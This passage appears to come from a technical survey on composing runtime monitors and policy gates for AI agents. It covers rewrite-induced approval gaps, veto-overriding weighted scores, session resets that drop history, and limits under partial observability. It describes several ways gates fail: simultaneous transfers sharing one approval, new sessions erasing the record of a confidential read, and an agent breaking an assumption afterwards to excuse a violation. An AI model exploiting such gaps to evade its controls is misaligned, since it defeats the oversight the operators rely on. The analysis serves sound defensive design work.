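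In parallel composition, both monitors receive the original proposals. One scheme releases the shorter of the two outputs, which is correct for two safety properties but not for all regular properties. If one team requires emails to be sent in pairs and another requires batches of three, then after four proposals the first team's monitor releases four emails and the second's releases three. Releasing the shorter output breaks the pair rule. Another scheme releases actions only when both monitors would release everything proposed so far, which first happens here after six proposals. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that, for all regular properties, this scheme has the same output as a single monitor for the conjunction.

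The proofs rely on each monitor's output being a prefix of what the program proposed. A control that adds a disclaimer to an email changes the content of the action, so its output is no longer a prefix. A monitor that approved the original email has therefore not checked the email that the customer receives.

### A purchase order that changes after approval

Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, examines this problem in a simulated purchasing workflow. An agent orders stock, and three gates check each order:

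- The authority gate checks whether the agent may place an order of this value.
- The budget gate checks the predicted cost and carbon emissions.
- The evidence gate checks the data behind the order. If it finds a fault that it can correct, such as an out-of-date unit cost, it substitutes a trusted value from its store.

The workflow uses open retail data with invented metadata and injected faults. It doesn't include a language model, so the study shows how the gates interact but not how often a real agent would have problems.

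In one decision, faulty data puts the order's value at 31.06, below the authority gate's cap of 35.54. If all three gates check the original order once, the authority gate approves it. The evidence gate then corrects the unit cost, which raises the order's value to 40.02. The order goes out 4.48 above the cap, although every gate worked as its owner intended. If the gates check the corrected order instead, the authority gate holds it for a person to review.

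Besanson calls this remediation-induced control coupling. Let *G_j*(*a*) be control *j*'s verdict on an action *a*, and let *ρ_i* be the rewrite that control *i* applies. The controls are coupled if the agent can propose some action *a* for which *G_j*(*a*) ≠ *G_j*(*ρ_i*(*a*)). If control *j* approved such an action, its approval no longer holds once control *i* rewrites the action.

Without rewriting, the order of the gates doesn't matter. Each gate in this system returns one of five responses, from least to most restrictive: "admit", "substitute", "degrade", "escalate" and "block". The system applies the most restrictive response returned. This is the maximum of the list of responses, so it doesn't depend on order or repetition, and adding a response can never make the result less restrictive. A program confirmed these laws for every list of up to four responses.

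Besanson compared a single check of the original order with a check of the corrected one, using 30 random seeds that each generated a different stream of decisions. The two methods gave different results on an average of 207.5 decisions per seed. In the one seed reported in detail, they differed on 239 of 10,164 decisions, and in all 239 the single check let through an order that broke a rule after its correction. A single check can also hold an order that would be acceptable once corrected, if the faulty unit cost is too high.

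These counts show that the failure occurs reliably whenever a correction moves an order across a limit. They are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the scenario places each cap midway between the order's values before and after correction.

### Two controls that rewrite the same order

In a second version of the workflow, the budget gate can also rewrite an order. If an order is too expensive, the gate reduces it to the largest quantity that fits both the cost budget and the carbon budget. Here the agent proposes ten units at a recorded unit cost of 5, but the correct unit cost is 10. The cost budget is 60 and the carbon budget is 10.

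| Step | Evidence gate first | Budget gate first |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 10 units, value 50 | 10 units, value 50 |
| After the first rewrite | unit cost corrected to 10, value 100 | fits the budgets, no change |
| After the second rewrite | reduced to 5 units, value 50 | unit cost corrected to 10, value 100 |
| Result | within both budgets | over the cost budget |

Besanson tried the controls in both sequences on a grid of 243 combinations of quantity, recorded cost, correct cost and the two budgets. The two sequences gave different results for 86 of the combinations. They also differed for 150 of 200 randomly chosen points off the grid, so the disagreement doesn't come from the grid's round numbers. The proportions depend on the ranges tested and wouldn't carry over to another company's orders.

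Correcting the unit cost first works because the budget gate then reduces the quantity, which leaves the corrected cost intact and so preserves the evidence rule. The reverse order can fail because the evidence gate's correction can break the budget rule. No order works for the email controls, since each can break the other's rule.

Besanson recommends treating the order of rewrites as part of the policy, with version numbers and an audit trail. Otherwise an engineer who rearranges the controls to make them faster could change which purchases go through. With three or more rewriting controls, fixing an order may not be enough, because a later rewrite can make an earlier one necessary again. The study leaves open, in general, when repeated rewriting stops and whether it always reaches the same result.

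### Checking the rewritten action again

Besanson's remedy is a protocol with two phases:

1. The controls rewrite the order in a fixed sequence, and the system recalculates every value that depends on the changes.
2. Every gate checks the final order, including the gates that rewrote it. The most restrictive response decides whether the order goes out.

The final phase works like the stack of blocking gates in Case 1, since all the gates judge the action that will take effect. An order therefore goes out only if it satisfies every gate at that moment. The proof rests on seven assumptions:

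- Each gate gives the same answer for the same inputs and memory.
- The number of rewrites is limited.
- Applying the same substitution twice has the same effect as applying it once.
- The evidence gate accepts the values it substitutes.
- The system recalculates every derived value that another gate uses.
- Every relevant gate checks the final order.
- Nothing the gates rely on changes between the final check and the purchase.

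The last assumption may be the hardest to guarantee in a busy system, where another order can use up the budget in the meantime. The recalculation is also easy to get wrong. If the system corrected the unit cost but kept the old total, the authority gate would check the final order against 31.06 and approve it again.

An audit found no violations in any of the 30 seeds. This result follows from the protocol if the code is correct, so the audit mainly tests the implementation. The protocol also never held an order that was authorised, within budget and based on clean data.

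Besanson shows that a single check is enough if the rewrites cannot change the other gates' verdicts on any order that might go out. For example, a control that corrects spelling in emails cannot affect a cap on transfers.

The same protocol would make the email stack sound. The disclaimer control and the length control would rewrite the 450-character reply, and the final check would block the result because half the disclaimer is missing. Compliant emails would still go out unchanged. The protocol cannot produce a compliant version of the blocked reply, so the customer receives nothing unless the assistant writes a shorter reply. If another rule sets a deadline for replying, blocking can lead to one of the dead ends in Case 2.

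### Adding up scores instead of taking the strictest verdict

A stack can lose its guarantees at the final check if it combines the gates' verdicts into a weighted score. Suppose gate *i* has a weight *wᵢ* ≥ 0 and gives an action a score *sᵢ* between 0 and 1, where 0 is a veto. The stack allows the action if the weighted sum of the scores is at least a threshold *τ* > 0.

A vetoed action scores highest if only the gate with the smallest weight vetoes it and every other gate gives it a 1. Its score is then *W* − *w*ₘᵢₙ, where *W* is the sum of all the weights and *w*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest. The stack can therefore override a veto exactly when

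*τ* ≤ *W* − *w*ₘᵢₙ.

With three gates of weight 1, a threshold of 2 lets an action pass when two gates approve it and the third vetoes it, but a threshold of 2.5 blocks any action that a gate vetoes. Besanson scores "escalate" as 0.25 rather than 0, so a stack that must also respect every request for human review needs a threshold above *W* − 0.75*w*ₘᵢₙ, which is 2.25 with these weights.

Three gates with five responses each have 125 possible combinations of verdicts, of which 98 include a "block" or an "escalate". In the worst setting tested, the weighted score allowed 48 of those 98. That setting puts all the weight on one gate and sets the threshold at 0.5, which effectively ignores the other two gates. The formula for the threshold is more useful than this worst case, because a company can apply it to its own weights. Besanson considers weighted scores appropriate for choosing among actions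 that every gate already accepts.

### Errors in the store of trusted values

The evidence gate corrects a faulty value by substituting the last value it admitted, which may itself be wrong. Suppose a unit cost is wrong but plausible, and no gate has a rule to detect the error. The evidence gate admits the cost and stores it. When a later record has an obviously faulty cost, the gate replaces that cost with the stored one. Checking the order again doesn't help, because every gate accepts the substitute. More generally, a combination of gates detects only the kinds of error that at least one of them detects.

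Besanson injected errors of this kind and counted the substitutions that used a contaminated value. Besanson also tested two changes to the store. Quarantine uses a value only after the gate has admitted three consistent values in a row, and the rolling median uses the middle of the last three values.

| Workflow | Original store | Quarantine | Median of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily orders | 14.70 | 0.20 | 1.83 |
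| Weekly orders | 1.83 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The figures are averages over 30 seeds. In the daily workflow, both changes reduced contamination in every seed. In the weekly workflow, some seeds had no contaminated substitutions to reduce, so the results failed the study's test, which required a reduction in every seed. These counts also don't measure the delay that quarantine causes. When a supplier really changes its price, the store keeps supplying the old price until the new one has appeared three times.

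## Case 4: constraints that apply only in some contexts

A payments agent can transfer money, but a manager is supposed to approve its work. One approval covers a whole run. The company could write the rule in two ways:

- No transfer before approval.
- No transfer if approval never comes.

The rules differ only for runs in which the agent makes a transfer first and the manager approves later. The first rule forbids such runs and the second accepts them.

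"No transfer before approval" is a safety property. If a trace violates it, some transfer has no approval before it. The prefix ending with that transfer is bad, because no later step can put an approval before that transfer.

"No transfer if approval never comes" is not a safety property. Every trace that consists of a transfer, *k* idle steps, an approval and then idling forever complies with the rule. As *k* grows, these traces converge to a transfer followed by idling forever, which violates the rule because approval never comes. The rule is therefore not closed. A gate that lets the transfer through can never detect a violation at any particular step, since the manager might still approve at the next one.

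### When a conditional rule is a safety property

Both rules make a constraint depend on a context. Let *C* be the set of traces in which the context holds and *P* the constraint. A trace satisfies "if *C*, then *P*" if it lies outside *C* or inside *P*, so the conditional rule is the set

(complement of *C*) ∪ *P*.

The conditional rule "if *C*, then *P*" is a safety property whenever *P* is one and *C* is open, meaning that every execution in *C* has a finite prefix that guarantees *C* holds. The complement of *C* is then closed, so the rule is a union of two safety properties, which is always a safety property. A prefix is bad for the rule exactly when it guarantees that *C* holds and is bad for *P*.

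A context can be open even if an observer can never confirm that it does not hold. For example, "someone declares an emergency at some point" is an open context, although an observer who has seen no emergency declared so far can never be sure that none will be.

The conditional rule is a safety property for every safety property *P* only if *C* is open. To see why, let *P* be the empty set, which is a safety property that no trace satisfies. The conditional rule is then the complement of *C*, which is closed only if *C* is open. For one particular *P*, the conditional rule is a safety property exactly when the traces in *C* that violate *P* form an open set.

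"Approval never comes" is itself a safety property, because once an approval arrives, no later event can undo the violation. It would be enforceable as a constraint, but it causes trouble as a context because the conditional rule contains the context's complement. Alpern and Schneider note that the complement of a safety property need not be a safety property.

"No transfer before approval" avoids the problem because the context is re-evaluated at each step. It combines one rule for each *n*: if the first *n* steps contain no approval, the next step is not a transfer. The first *n* steps determine whether that rule applies, so each rule is a safety property, and so is their intersection.

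FORGE, the policy system from Case 2, takes the same approach. In an example from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, it denies a protected call if the fact "HasApproval" is absent. If FORGE cannot derive a fact from its records, it treats that fact as false, so an approval counts only if it has arrived by the time of the call.

### Four contexts for an agent

The table applies the criterion to rules about the user's role, an emergency, late approval and a test account. The last column shows whether a gate can enforce each rule soundly and transparently.

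| Rule | Safety property? | Enforceable by a gate? |
|---|---|---|
| If the user logs in as a trainee, no transfer exceeds $100 | yes | yes |
| After someone declares an emergency, no transfers | yes | yes |
| If someone declares an emergency at any point, no transfers in the whole run | yes | no |
| Every transfer gets approval, before or after it happens | no | no |
| Every transfer gets approval no later than 24 hours after it happens | yes | no |
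| While this is a test account, no real payments | yes | yes |
| If this stays a test account forever, no real payments | no | no |

The user's role is the easiest context to handle if the run begins with a login and the role never changes, because the first step then fixes the role for the whole run. The gate must also have access to the role; Case 5 covers hidden facts. If an administrator can promote the user during the run, the rule should refer to the user's role at the time of each transfer.

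*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) suggests checking a policy once, before a task starts, if it depends only on the agent's registered identity. It includes limits on operating hours in this group. But an agent that starts a minute before closing time could then work through the night, so a gate has to check the time again at each step.

The two emergency rules show that an open context is not always enough for enforcement. Suppose the agent makes a transfer in the morning and someone declares an emergency in the afternoon. If the rule covers the whole run, the declaration completes the violation, and a gate can't block the declaration. That rule is a safety property but not a prohibition, so the stacking argument from Case 1 does not cover it. The rule that applies only after the declaration is a prohibition, because only a transfer can break it.

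Late approval is useful when a payment is urgent and the manager is asleep. Without a deadline, a rule that allows late approval is not a safety property, for the same reason as "no transfer if approval never comes". A 24-hour deadline makes the rule a safety property, but then the passing of time completes the violation, as in Case 2. If the bank can reverse payments, the company could have the monitor reverse any transfer that has no approval after 24 hours, and count a reversed transfer as compliant. For irreversible payments, approval has to come before the transfer.

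A rule that requires prior approval must also define how much each approval covers. Kaptein and colleagues describe a policy under which a high-risk agent may take an external action only if its path contains a human approval. Under this policy, one approval covers every later external action. Dogwood, a language that AWS released in August 2026, extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's past actions. AWS's guide to Dogwood, *Authoring temporal policies*, includes a stricter rule that permits a transfer only if no other transfer has completed since the last approval.

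Even this version seems to have a gap. If the agent requests two transfers at once, neither has completed when the engine checks the other, so both can pass on one approval. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the same weakness in a spending cap. Three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 all pass a $5,000 cap that adds up completed transfers, while a cap that adds up requests stops the third. Counting requests instead of completed transfers would not fix the approval rule, however. The engine includes the current request in the history, so each transfer would use up its own approval.

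A rule that forbids real payments "as long as this remains a test account" is ambiguous. The company probably means that the agent must make none before the account goes live, which a gate can check payment by payment. But the rule could also mean that a real payment is a violation only if the account never goes live, in which case someone could excuse a payment made today by converting the account next year.

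The phrase can also grant a permission, such as skipping approval. A gate can check the account's status at each transfer, which is enough if test transfers are harmless. But the company may also want no live account to have unapproved transfers in its history. Then converting a test account to a live one can complete a violation, just as declaring an emergency did. A gate can prevent this by blocking the conversion until someone has reviewed the earlier transfers.

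### Exceptions and rules that permit

An exception adds to the set of traces that a rule allows. "*P* unless *E*" is the union *P* ∪ *E*, which is a safety property if *P* and *E* both are. Teams can therefore loosen a stack of constraints by adding exceptions, whereas adding prohibitions can only make it stricter.

Policy engines usually apply exceptions to individual actions, not whole runs. Suppose one rule permits payments to Ana and another permits payments to Ben. The union of the sets of traces the two rules permit contains runs that pay only Ana and runs that pay only Ben. An engine that checks each payment separately also allows a run that pays both.

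If an engine's decision depends only on the prefix and the proposed action, the runs it allows form a safety property however it combines the rules, though the combined rule can still be one that no team wanted. Every other run contains a first action that the engine would have denied, and the prefix ending with that action is a bad prefix.

XACML 3.0, an access-control standard from the industry body OASIS, lets policy writers choose how to combine rules. Under "deny-overrides", one denial outweighs any number of permissions. Under "permit-overrides", one permission outweighs any number of denials. Suppose three teams write rules for the payments agent:

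- Finance denies transfers over $1,000.
- Legal denies transfers after the user has revoked access.
- Operations permits transfers during an emergency, so that the agent can exceed the finance team's limit.

The agent now proposes a transfer of $5,000.

| Situation | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | Exception applies only to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency, access active | deny | deny | deny |
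| Emergency, access active | deny | permit | permit |
| Emergency, access revoked | deny | permit | deny |

Under deny-overrides, the exception to the finance team's limit has no effect, while under permit-overrides it also cancels the legal team's rule. The last column presumably shows what the teams intended. XACML can express this by nesting policies. Permit-overrides combines the limit and its exception into one policy, and deny-overrides then combines that policy with the legal team's. In Cedar, the finance team can put the exception in an "unless" clause of its own rule, where it cannot affect other teams' rules.

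XACML's other methods have their own risks. "First-applicable" uses the first rule that matches, so a new rule at the top of the list can loosen or tighten the policy. "Permit-unless-deny" permits an action unless some rule returns a denial, so a prohibition that crashes doesn't block the action. Under deny-overrides, the same crash produces the result "Indeterminate" unless another rule denies the action. "Only-one-applicable" returns "Indeterminate" if more than one policy applies, so the policy writers have to resolve the overlap.

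Amazon's agent gateway combines Dogwood rules the way it combines Cedar rules, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. A new permit can therefore widen what the agent may do, but it can't override an existing prohibition. InfoQ reports that Cedar's formal analysis tools do not support conditions that refer to past actions, so if any rule contains one, it may be difficult to find out what a new permit allows.

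The history that these rules use can also disappear. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine checks only events from the current session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. A new session drops the agent's earlier approvals, which makes the policy stricter. But it also drops the record that the agent has read a confidential file, so a rule that forbids email after such a read no longer applies.

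Other agent systems rank their rules. CUGA, an agent from IBM, can pause for human approval before it uses a sensitive tool. If several approval policies match, only the one with the highest priority applies (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026, *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*). A company can also configure automatic approval, so a new high-priority policy that approves a call automatically could override another team's requirement that a person approve it.

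### Rules that assume other rules

Suppose the payments agent can also add suppliers to the company's directory. Two teams want to keep out fake suppliers, and each relies on the other:

- The payment team wants the agent to pay only genuine suppliers. Its gate checks that a supplier is in the directory, and assumes that the directory lists only genuine ones.
- The directory team wants the agent to add only genuine suppliers. Its gate checks that the company has paid the supplier before, and assumes that the company pays only genuine ones.

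The reasoning is circular, but it works if all existing entries and past payments are genuine. The first payment to a fake supplier would need a fake entry already in the directory, and the first fake entry would need an earlier payment to a fake supplier, so neither can happen.

Circular promises that something will eventually happen can all be kept without it ever happening. Suppose the payment team promises to eventually pay every new supplier that eventually enters the directory, and the directory team promises to eventually add every new supplier that the company eventually pays. If neither team does anything, both keep their promises, but the new supplier is never added or paid.

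Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, draw this distinction with two processes that repeatedly copy each other's variable. Both variables start at 0, and each process keeps its own at 0 as long as the other does, so both stay at 0. Each process also guarantees that its variable eventually becomes 1 if the other's does, but neither ever does. Abadi and Lamport call failures of this second guarantee "sins of omission", because they don't occur at any particular moment. *A Logical View of Composition* notes that this kind of circular reasoning is unsound in general, but sound for safety properties under some additional hypotheses.

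The exact form of the rule matters too. Let *E* be the assumption and *M* the guarantee, both safety properties. The rule "if *E*, then *M*" uses *E* as a context. Because *E* is closed but usually not open, the rule may not be a safety property. For example, if the agent pays a fake supplier while the directory is clean, a fake entry added a year later makes the assumption false, so the payment no longer violates the rule.

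Abadi and Lamport had used the plain form in earlier work. They replaced it with the requirement that *M* remain true at least one step longer than *E*. For safety properties, this means that every trace *t* must meet the condition

for every *n* ≥ 0, if *tₙ* is good for *E*, then *tₙ₊₁* is good for *M*.

The first *n* + 1 steps settle whether the condition holds for a given *n*, so this rule is always a safety property.

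The stepwise form also makes the circular argument valid. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be nonempty safety properties, each guaranteed on the assumption that the other holds. The empty prefix is good for both. If *tₙ* is good for both, the two stepwise rules make *tₙ₊₁* good for both. Every prefix of *t* is therefore good for both, and since both sets are closed, *t* belongs to both. The plain forms are not enough, because a trace that violates both *M*₁ and *M*₂ satisfies "if *M*₁, then *M*₂" and "if *M*₂, then *M*₁".

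Each guarantee also has to outlast its assumption, because otherwise one step could break both. Suppose a single tool call adds a supplier to the directory and pays it. If each gate treats the other half of the call as already done, the payment gate finds the supplier in the directory, the directory gate finds a payment, and both approve a fake supplier. Each gate has to check the records as they were before the call.

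Abadi and Lamport point out that a system can't benefit from the looser plain form unless it can predict that its environment will break the assumption later. This is less reassuring when the constraints are stacked on one agent, because the same agent acts under both rules and could break the guarantee, then break the assumption to excuse itself.

### Removing a rule that others rely on

A company can remove one constraint and the rest still hold, unless one of them assumes the removed constraint.

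Suppose the company removes the directory gate because it slows down the registration of new suppliers. A forged invoice then leads the agent to add a fake supplier. The payment gate finds the supplier in the directory and allows the payment. The payment gate still satisfies its stepwise rule, because the rule imposes no further requirements once the directory contains a fake entry. Any test that starts from a clean directory will also pass.

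Adding a permit can have the same effect. In an example from AWS, two permits form a chain. The agent may read an account's transaction history only if it has looked up a balance in the last five minutes, and it may transfer money only if it has read a transaction history in the last five minutes. If someone deletes the first permit, the agent can no longer read histories, so it can't make transfers. But suppose the support team adds an unconditional permit to read histories, which seems harmless. The agent can now transfer money without looking up a balance, even though nobody has changed the transfer rule.

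According to AWS, the engine ends open sessions when someone adds or updates a rule about past actions, because the sessions' recorded history may not match the new rules. Ending them prevents decisions that mix old and new rules, but it can't restore a check that the new rules no longer require.

A safer transfer rule would itself require both lookups, which Dogwood can express in a single condition. The payment team has a harder problem, because its gate may be unable to check independently whether a supplier is genuine. The team could at least record that its rule depends on the directory gate, so that nobody can remove that gate without the team's agreement.

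## Case 5: constraints on facts the monitor cannot see

A company keeps its personnel files and its legal files in one archive. Each file has a label, but the label is lost when the assistant downloads the file, so the gates on outgoing email can detect only that an attachment comes from the archive. The personnel team forbids sending personnel files outside the company, and the legal team forbids sending legal files outside. Neither team wants to block email that its own rule permits, so each team's gate blocks an email only if it would break that team's rule whatever the attachment's label is.

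The assistant now proposes emailing an archive file to a customer. The personnel gate allows this because the file might be a legal file, and the legal gate allows it because the file might be a personnel file. The email goes out and breaks one of the two rules, whichever label is correct. A single monitor enforcing both rules would have blocked the email without needing the label.

This is the reverse of Case 2, where a monitor could enforce each rule alone but not both together. Here no gate can enforce the personnel rule soundly and transparently, because it would have to block personnel files and allow legal files when the evidence available to it is identical. A gate can enforce both rules together exactly, by stopping every outgoing email that contains an archive file.

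The results in the earlier cases assume that a monitor can observe whatever the rules mention. Basin and colleagues require every element of a trace to be "visible to a system observer", including clock ticks and other events that the monitor cannot stop (Case 2). Ray's theorem about gates holds relative to a fixed list of predicates that the gate can query. A gate can enforce the personnel rule if "this is a personnel file" is on the list. Otherwise, the rule is still a safety property of what really happens, but the gate cannot recognise its good prefixes.

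### Cautious and permissive versions of a rule

Let *o* be a function that maps each step to what the monitors observe. For example, "download a personnel file" and "download a legal file" both become "download an archive file", while "email the file outside" stays the same. Applying *o* to every step turns a full trace *t* into an observed trace *o*(*t*). Two full traces are lookalikes if they have the same observed trace, and a monitor has to treat lookalikes the same way.

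A constraint *P* on full traces has two natural translations into a constraint on observed traces. In both, *y* is an observed trace that at least one full trace produces.

- The cautious version, cau(*P*), contains *y* if every full trace *t* with *o*(*t*) = *y* is in *P*.
- The permissive version, per(*P*), contains *y* if some full trace *t* with *o*(*t*) = *y* is in *P*.

Cautious versions commute with intersection:

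cau(*P* ∩ *Q*) = cau(*P*) ∩ cau(*Q*).

An observed trace belongs to the left side if every full trace that could have produced it satisfies both *P* and *Q*. This is equivalent to all of them satisfying *P* and all of them satisfying *Q*, which is the condition for belonging to the right side. The argument works for any number of constraints, even infinitely many.

For permissive versions, only one direction holds:

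per(*P* ∩ *Q*) ⊆ per(*P*) ∩ per(*Q*).

If a full trace behind *y* satisfies both rules, *y* is in both sets on the right. But *y* is also in both sets if one full trace behind it satisfies *P* and a different one satisfies *Q*. In the archive example, *y* is a download followed by an email. The full trace with a legal file satisfies the personnel rule, the one with a personnel file satisfies the legal rule, and no full trace behind *y* satisfies both.

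The table shows how the gates respond to an outgoing archive file when the evidence leaves different labels open. Neither rule restricts press releases.

| Labels the file might have | Two permissive gates | One permissive gate for both rules | Two cautious gates | One cautious gate for both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | block | block | block | block |
| Personnel or legal | allow | block | block | block |
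| Personnel, legal or press release | allow | allow | block | block |
| Press release | allow | allow | allow | allow |

The two cautious columns always agree. A cautious gate allows an action only if adding it to any full prefix that matches the observations would give a good prefix. If all the rules are prohibitions and the gates share the same observations, the stacking argument from Case 1 applies to each of those prefixes, so separate cautious gates are equivalent to one cautious gate for the conjunction.

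The reverse holds for rules that grant permission, because permissive versions commute with unions and cautious ones do not. Suppose an outside firm handles both payroll and lawsuits. One team permits sending it personnel files, and another permits sending it legal files. An archive file falls under one permit or the other, but an engine that cannot tell which, and must confirm a single permit, refuses to send it.

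### What caution costs

A cautious gate blocks a compliant run whenever the run has a lookalike that breaks the rule. For a stack, the loss is the set of runs that satisfy every rule but have a lookalike that breaks at least one.

Suppose the archive holds 3 personnel files, 2 legal files and 95 press releases. If the gates can't distinguish them, the cautious personnel gate alone stops all 100 files, including 97 that its own rule permits. Adding the cautious legal gate changes nothing, since every file, including the 95 press releases, is already blocked.

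Now suppose that the gates can observe which of two folders a file came from. The first folder holds the 3 personnel files and 37 press releases, and the second holds the 2 legal files and 58 press releases. The personnel gate stops every file from the first folder, and the legal gate stops every file from the second. Each team could reasonably accept the losses from its own gate, but together the gates stop all email from the archive, so the company again loses all 95 press releases.

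Deciding at random doesn't avoid the problem. A gate that allows archive emails with probability *p* lets out a forbidden file with probability *p* and blocks a harmless lookalike with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves more generally that no admission rule can be both reliable and useful if two states give identical observations, however many tests the monitor runs first. Tests that partly distinguish the states relax this limit only in proportion to how well they distinguish them.

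The same paper gives two ways to stay safe without knowing the current state. One is to establish in advance that the dangerous state cannot arise, which the company could do by moving its press releases to a separate archive. The other is to allow only actions that are acceptable in both states, such as telling the customer whom to ask for the file. The company can also change what the gates observe by keeping the label attached to the file.

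An auditor who examines records afterwards faces the same limit. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves that no monitor can be both sound and complete if a compliant and a violating state look the same to it. The paper applies this result to records of agents working together, where an auditor who receives only the pattern of links, without labels, times or identities, cannot recover some of the differences that matter.

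### Hidden numbers without a limit

Hiding a fact can also turn a safety property into a different kind of property. Suppose a partner's server picks a whole number *n* when the assistant starts a session, and the assistant must stop the session within *n* ticks. The assistant's monitor observes the start, the ticks and the stop, but not *n*.

The rule on full traces is a safety property, because a start with limit *n* followed by *n* + 1 ticks is a bad prefix. An observed trace with a start, *k* ticks, a stop and then idling forever complies with the permissive version, because *n* might have been *k* or more. As *k* grows, these traces converge to a start followed by ticks forever. That infinite trace violates the rule for every possible *n*, so the permissive version is not closed.

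A permissive monitor would therefore never intervene, because after any finite number of ticks, the run could still satisfy the constraint if *n* were larger. Someone who saw the whole infinite session, though, would be certain of a violation.

The cautious version remains a safety property if any step can follow any prefix. If *y* is not in cau(*P*), then some full trace *t* behind *y* violates *P* and has a bad prefix *tₙ*. Any other observed trace that agrees with *y* for the first *n* steps also has a full trace behind it that begins with *tₙ*, because the rest can be filled in with any steps that match the observations. That full trace violates *P* too, so the first *n* steps of *y* are a bad prefix for cau(*P*). In the example, however, the cautious version is nearly useless, because *n* might be 0 and the assistant therefore has to stop before the first tick.

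The permissive version also stays closed if a finite-state automaton can check the rule. After each observation, a monitor can list the states the automaton might be in if the run has complied so far. If the list becomes empty, a violation is certain. The remaining step is to prove that if the list never becomes empty, some compliant full trace explains the entire run.

For every *k*, some sequence of *k* automaton states fits the first *k* observations. Because the automaton has finitely many states, the argument used earlier for infinite collections of rules gives a single infinite sequence of states that fits all the observations. The full steps between those states form a trace that the automaton never rejects, which is the required explanation.

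In the session example, the automaton has to remember how many ticks remain, so it has infinitely many states. After any number of ticks, the monitor's list still contains every whole number. But if the server never picks a number above 100, the list becomes empty at the 101st tick. The limit has to be reasonably small to be useful. A server that stores *n* in 64 bits has finitely many options, but the list would take too long to run out.

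### Observability in supervisory control

Control engineers have studied hidden events since the 1980s. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, review the main results. Let *K* be a set of event sequences that contains all prefixes of its members. *K* is observable if all lookalikes *s* and *s*′ in *K* and every event *σ* that can occur after *s*′ meet the condition

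*sσ* ∈ *K* ⇒ *s*′*σ* ∈ *K*.

In words, the observations so far always determine whether the next event is acceptable. A supervisor with partial observation can enforce exactly *K* if and only if *K* is observable and also controllable in the sense of Case 2. The personnel rule is not observable, because downloading a legal file and downloading a personnel file look the same to the monitor, but an email is acceptable after the first and not after the second. The conjunction of the two archive rules is observable, since it forbids the email in both cases.

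Observable rules can be stacked when the supervisors share the same observations. If *K*₁ and *K*₂ both contain *sσ* and *s*′, then *s*′*σ* is also in each set by that set's rule, so it is in the intersection. *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2018) proves the corresponding result for systems whose events have probabilities.

When a team's rule isn't observable, the team can look for a stricter one that is, but there may be no best choice. For the personnel rule, the company could let the assistant download anything but send nothing. Alternatively, the archive could withhold personnel files, and the assistant could then send whatever it downloads. Both options are observable, but their union is not, because it would allow both kinds of download while letting the assistant send only legal files. A union of observable rules is therefore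 not always observable, and in general there is no single most permissive solution.

Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, restore a best solution with a stricter condition, which compares each sequence with lookalikes from a fixed larger set, not only with those the rule itself permits. A union of rules that meet this condition also meets it, but an intersection may not. Every rule that meets the condition is also observable in the ordinary sense, so supervisors can still enforce a stack of such rules, which is their intersection, if each rule is controllable and contains every prefix of its sequences.

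According to Wonham and colleagues, an algorithm can check observability in time polynomial in the number of states, but no polynomial-time algorithm can construct the supervisor unless P = NP. Loosening a rule instead of tightening it can make the rule exponentially larger. *Complexity of Infimal Observable Superlanguages* (Masopust, 2017) studies the smallest observable rule that contains a given rule and all its prefixes. This is essentially the permissive version, since it allows an event if some lookalike history would make the event acceptable. For a rule with *n* states, the result can need at least ¾ · 2ⁿ − 1 states, so a rule with 20 states could grow to 786,431.

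### Gates that observe different things

Gates from different teams often don't share their observations. Suppose a company forbids sending one customer's file to another customer. The storage gate observes whose file it is but not the recipient, and the mail gate observes the recipient but not the owner. When the assistant tries to send Ana's file to Ben, neither gate has enough information to establish a violation. The storage gate's observations are consistent with sending the file to Ana, and the mail gate's are consistent with sending Ben his own file.

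Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016), in *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, discuss coobservability, the standard condition for supervisors that allow an event only if all of them agree. Roughly, whenever an event would break the requirement, at least one supervisor that can block it must be able to tell from its own observations that the event would do so. The rule about customers' files does not meet this condition.

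Cautious gates would enforce the rule, but each would stop every customer file, including Ana's file when it is being sent to Ana. Combining the two observations would solve the problem here. Wonham and colleagues report that protocols for such exchanges have proved extremely difficult to design in larger systems, because what each supervisor communicates affects what the others do.

An algorithm can efficiently check whether a requirement is coobservable. If the requirement isn't, no algorithm can decide in general whether some stricter version is. Procedures do exist for requirements that contain all their own prefixes, such as prohibitions, but the resulting supervisors may leave the system unable to finish its tasks.

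### Shields that track the possible states

Shields, which Case 2 described for circuits, can also restrict the actions of agents that learn by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built shields for agents that cannot observe their exact state. The shield keeps a list of the states that are still possible, called the belief support, and updates it after every action and observation. It allows an action only if the agent can still meet its safety requirement from every list that could result. For example, the shield would forbid switching on a light while a gas leak is still possible.

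The shield requires a model of which transitions between states are possible, but not how likely they are. If the only requirement is to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never occur, as long as it doesn't omit any that do. The results also show that agents given the list of possible states but no shield still made unsafe choices while learning, because the list summarises the past and doesn't rule out actions that lead to bad states later.

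This kind of shield is a cautious gate that also looks ahead, and it has the same drawbacks. It can be so strict that the agent performs worse, and if it only avoids bad states, it can block every action. Carr, Junges and colleagues therefore also required that the agent remain able to reach its goal. Deciding whether a safe strategy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. With *k* states, there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible lists.

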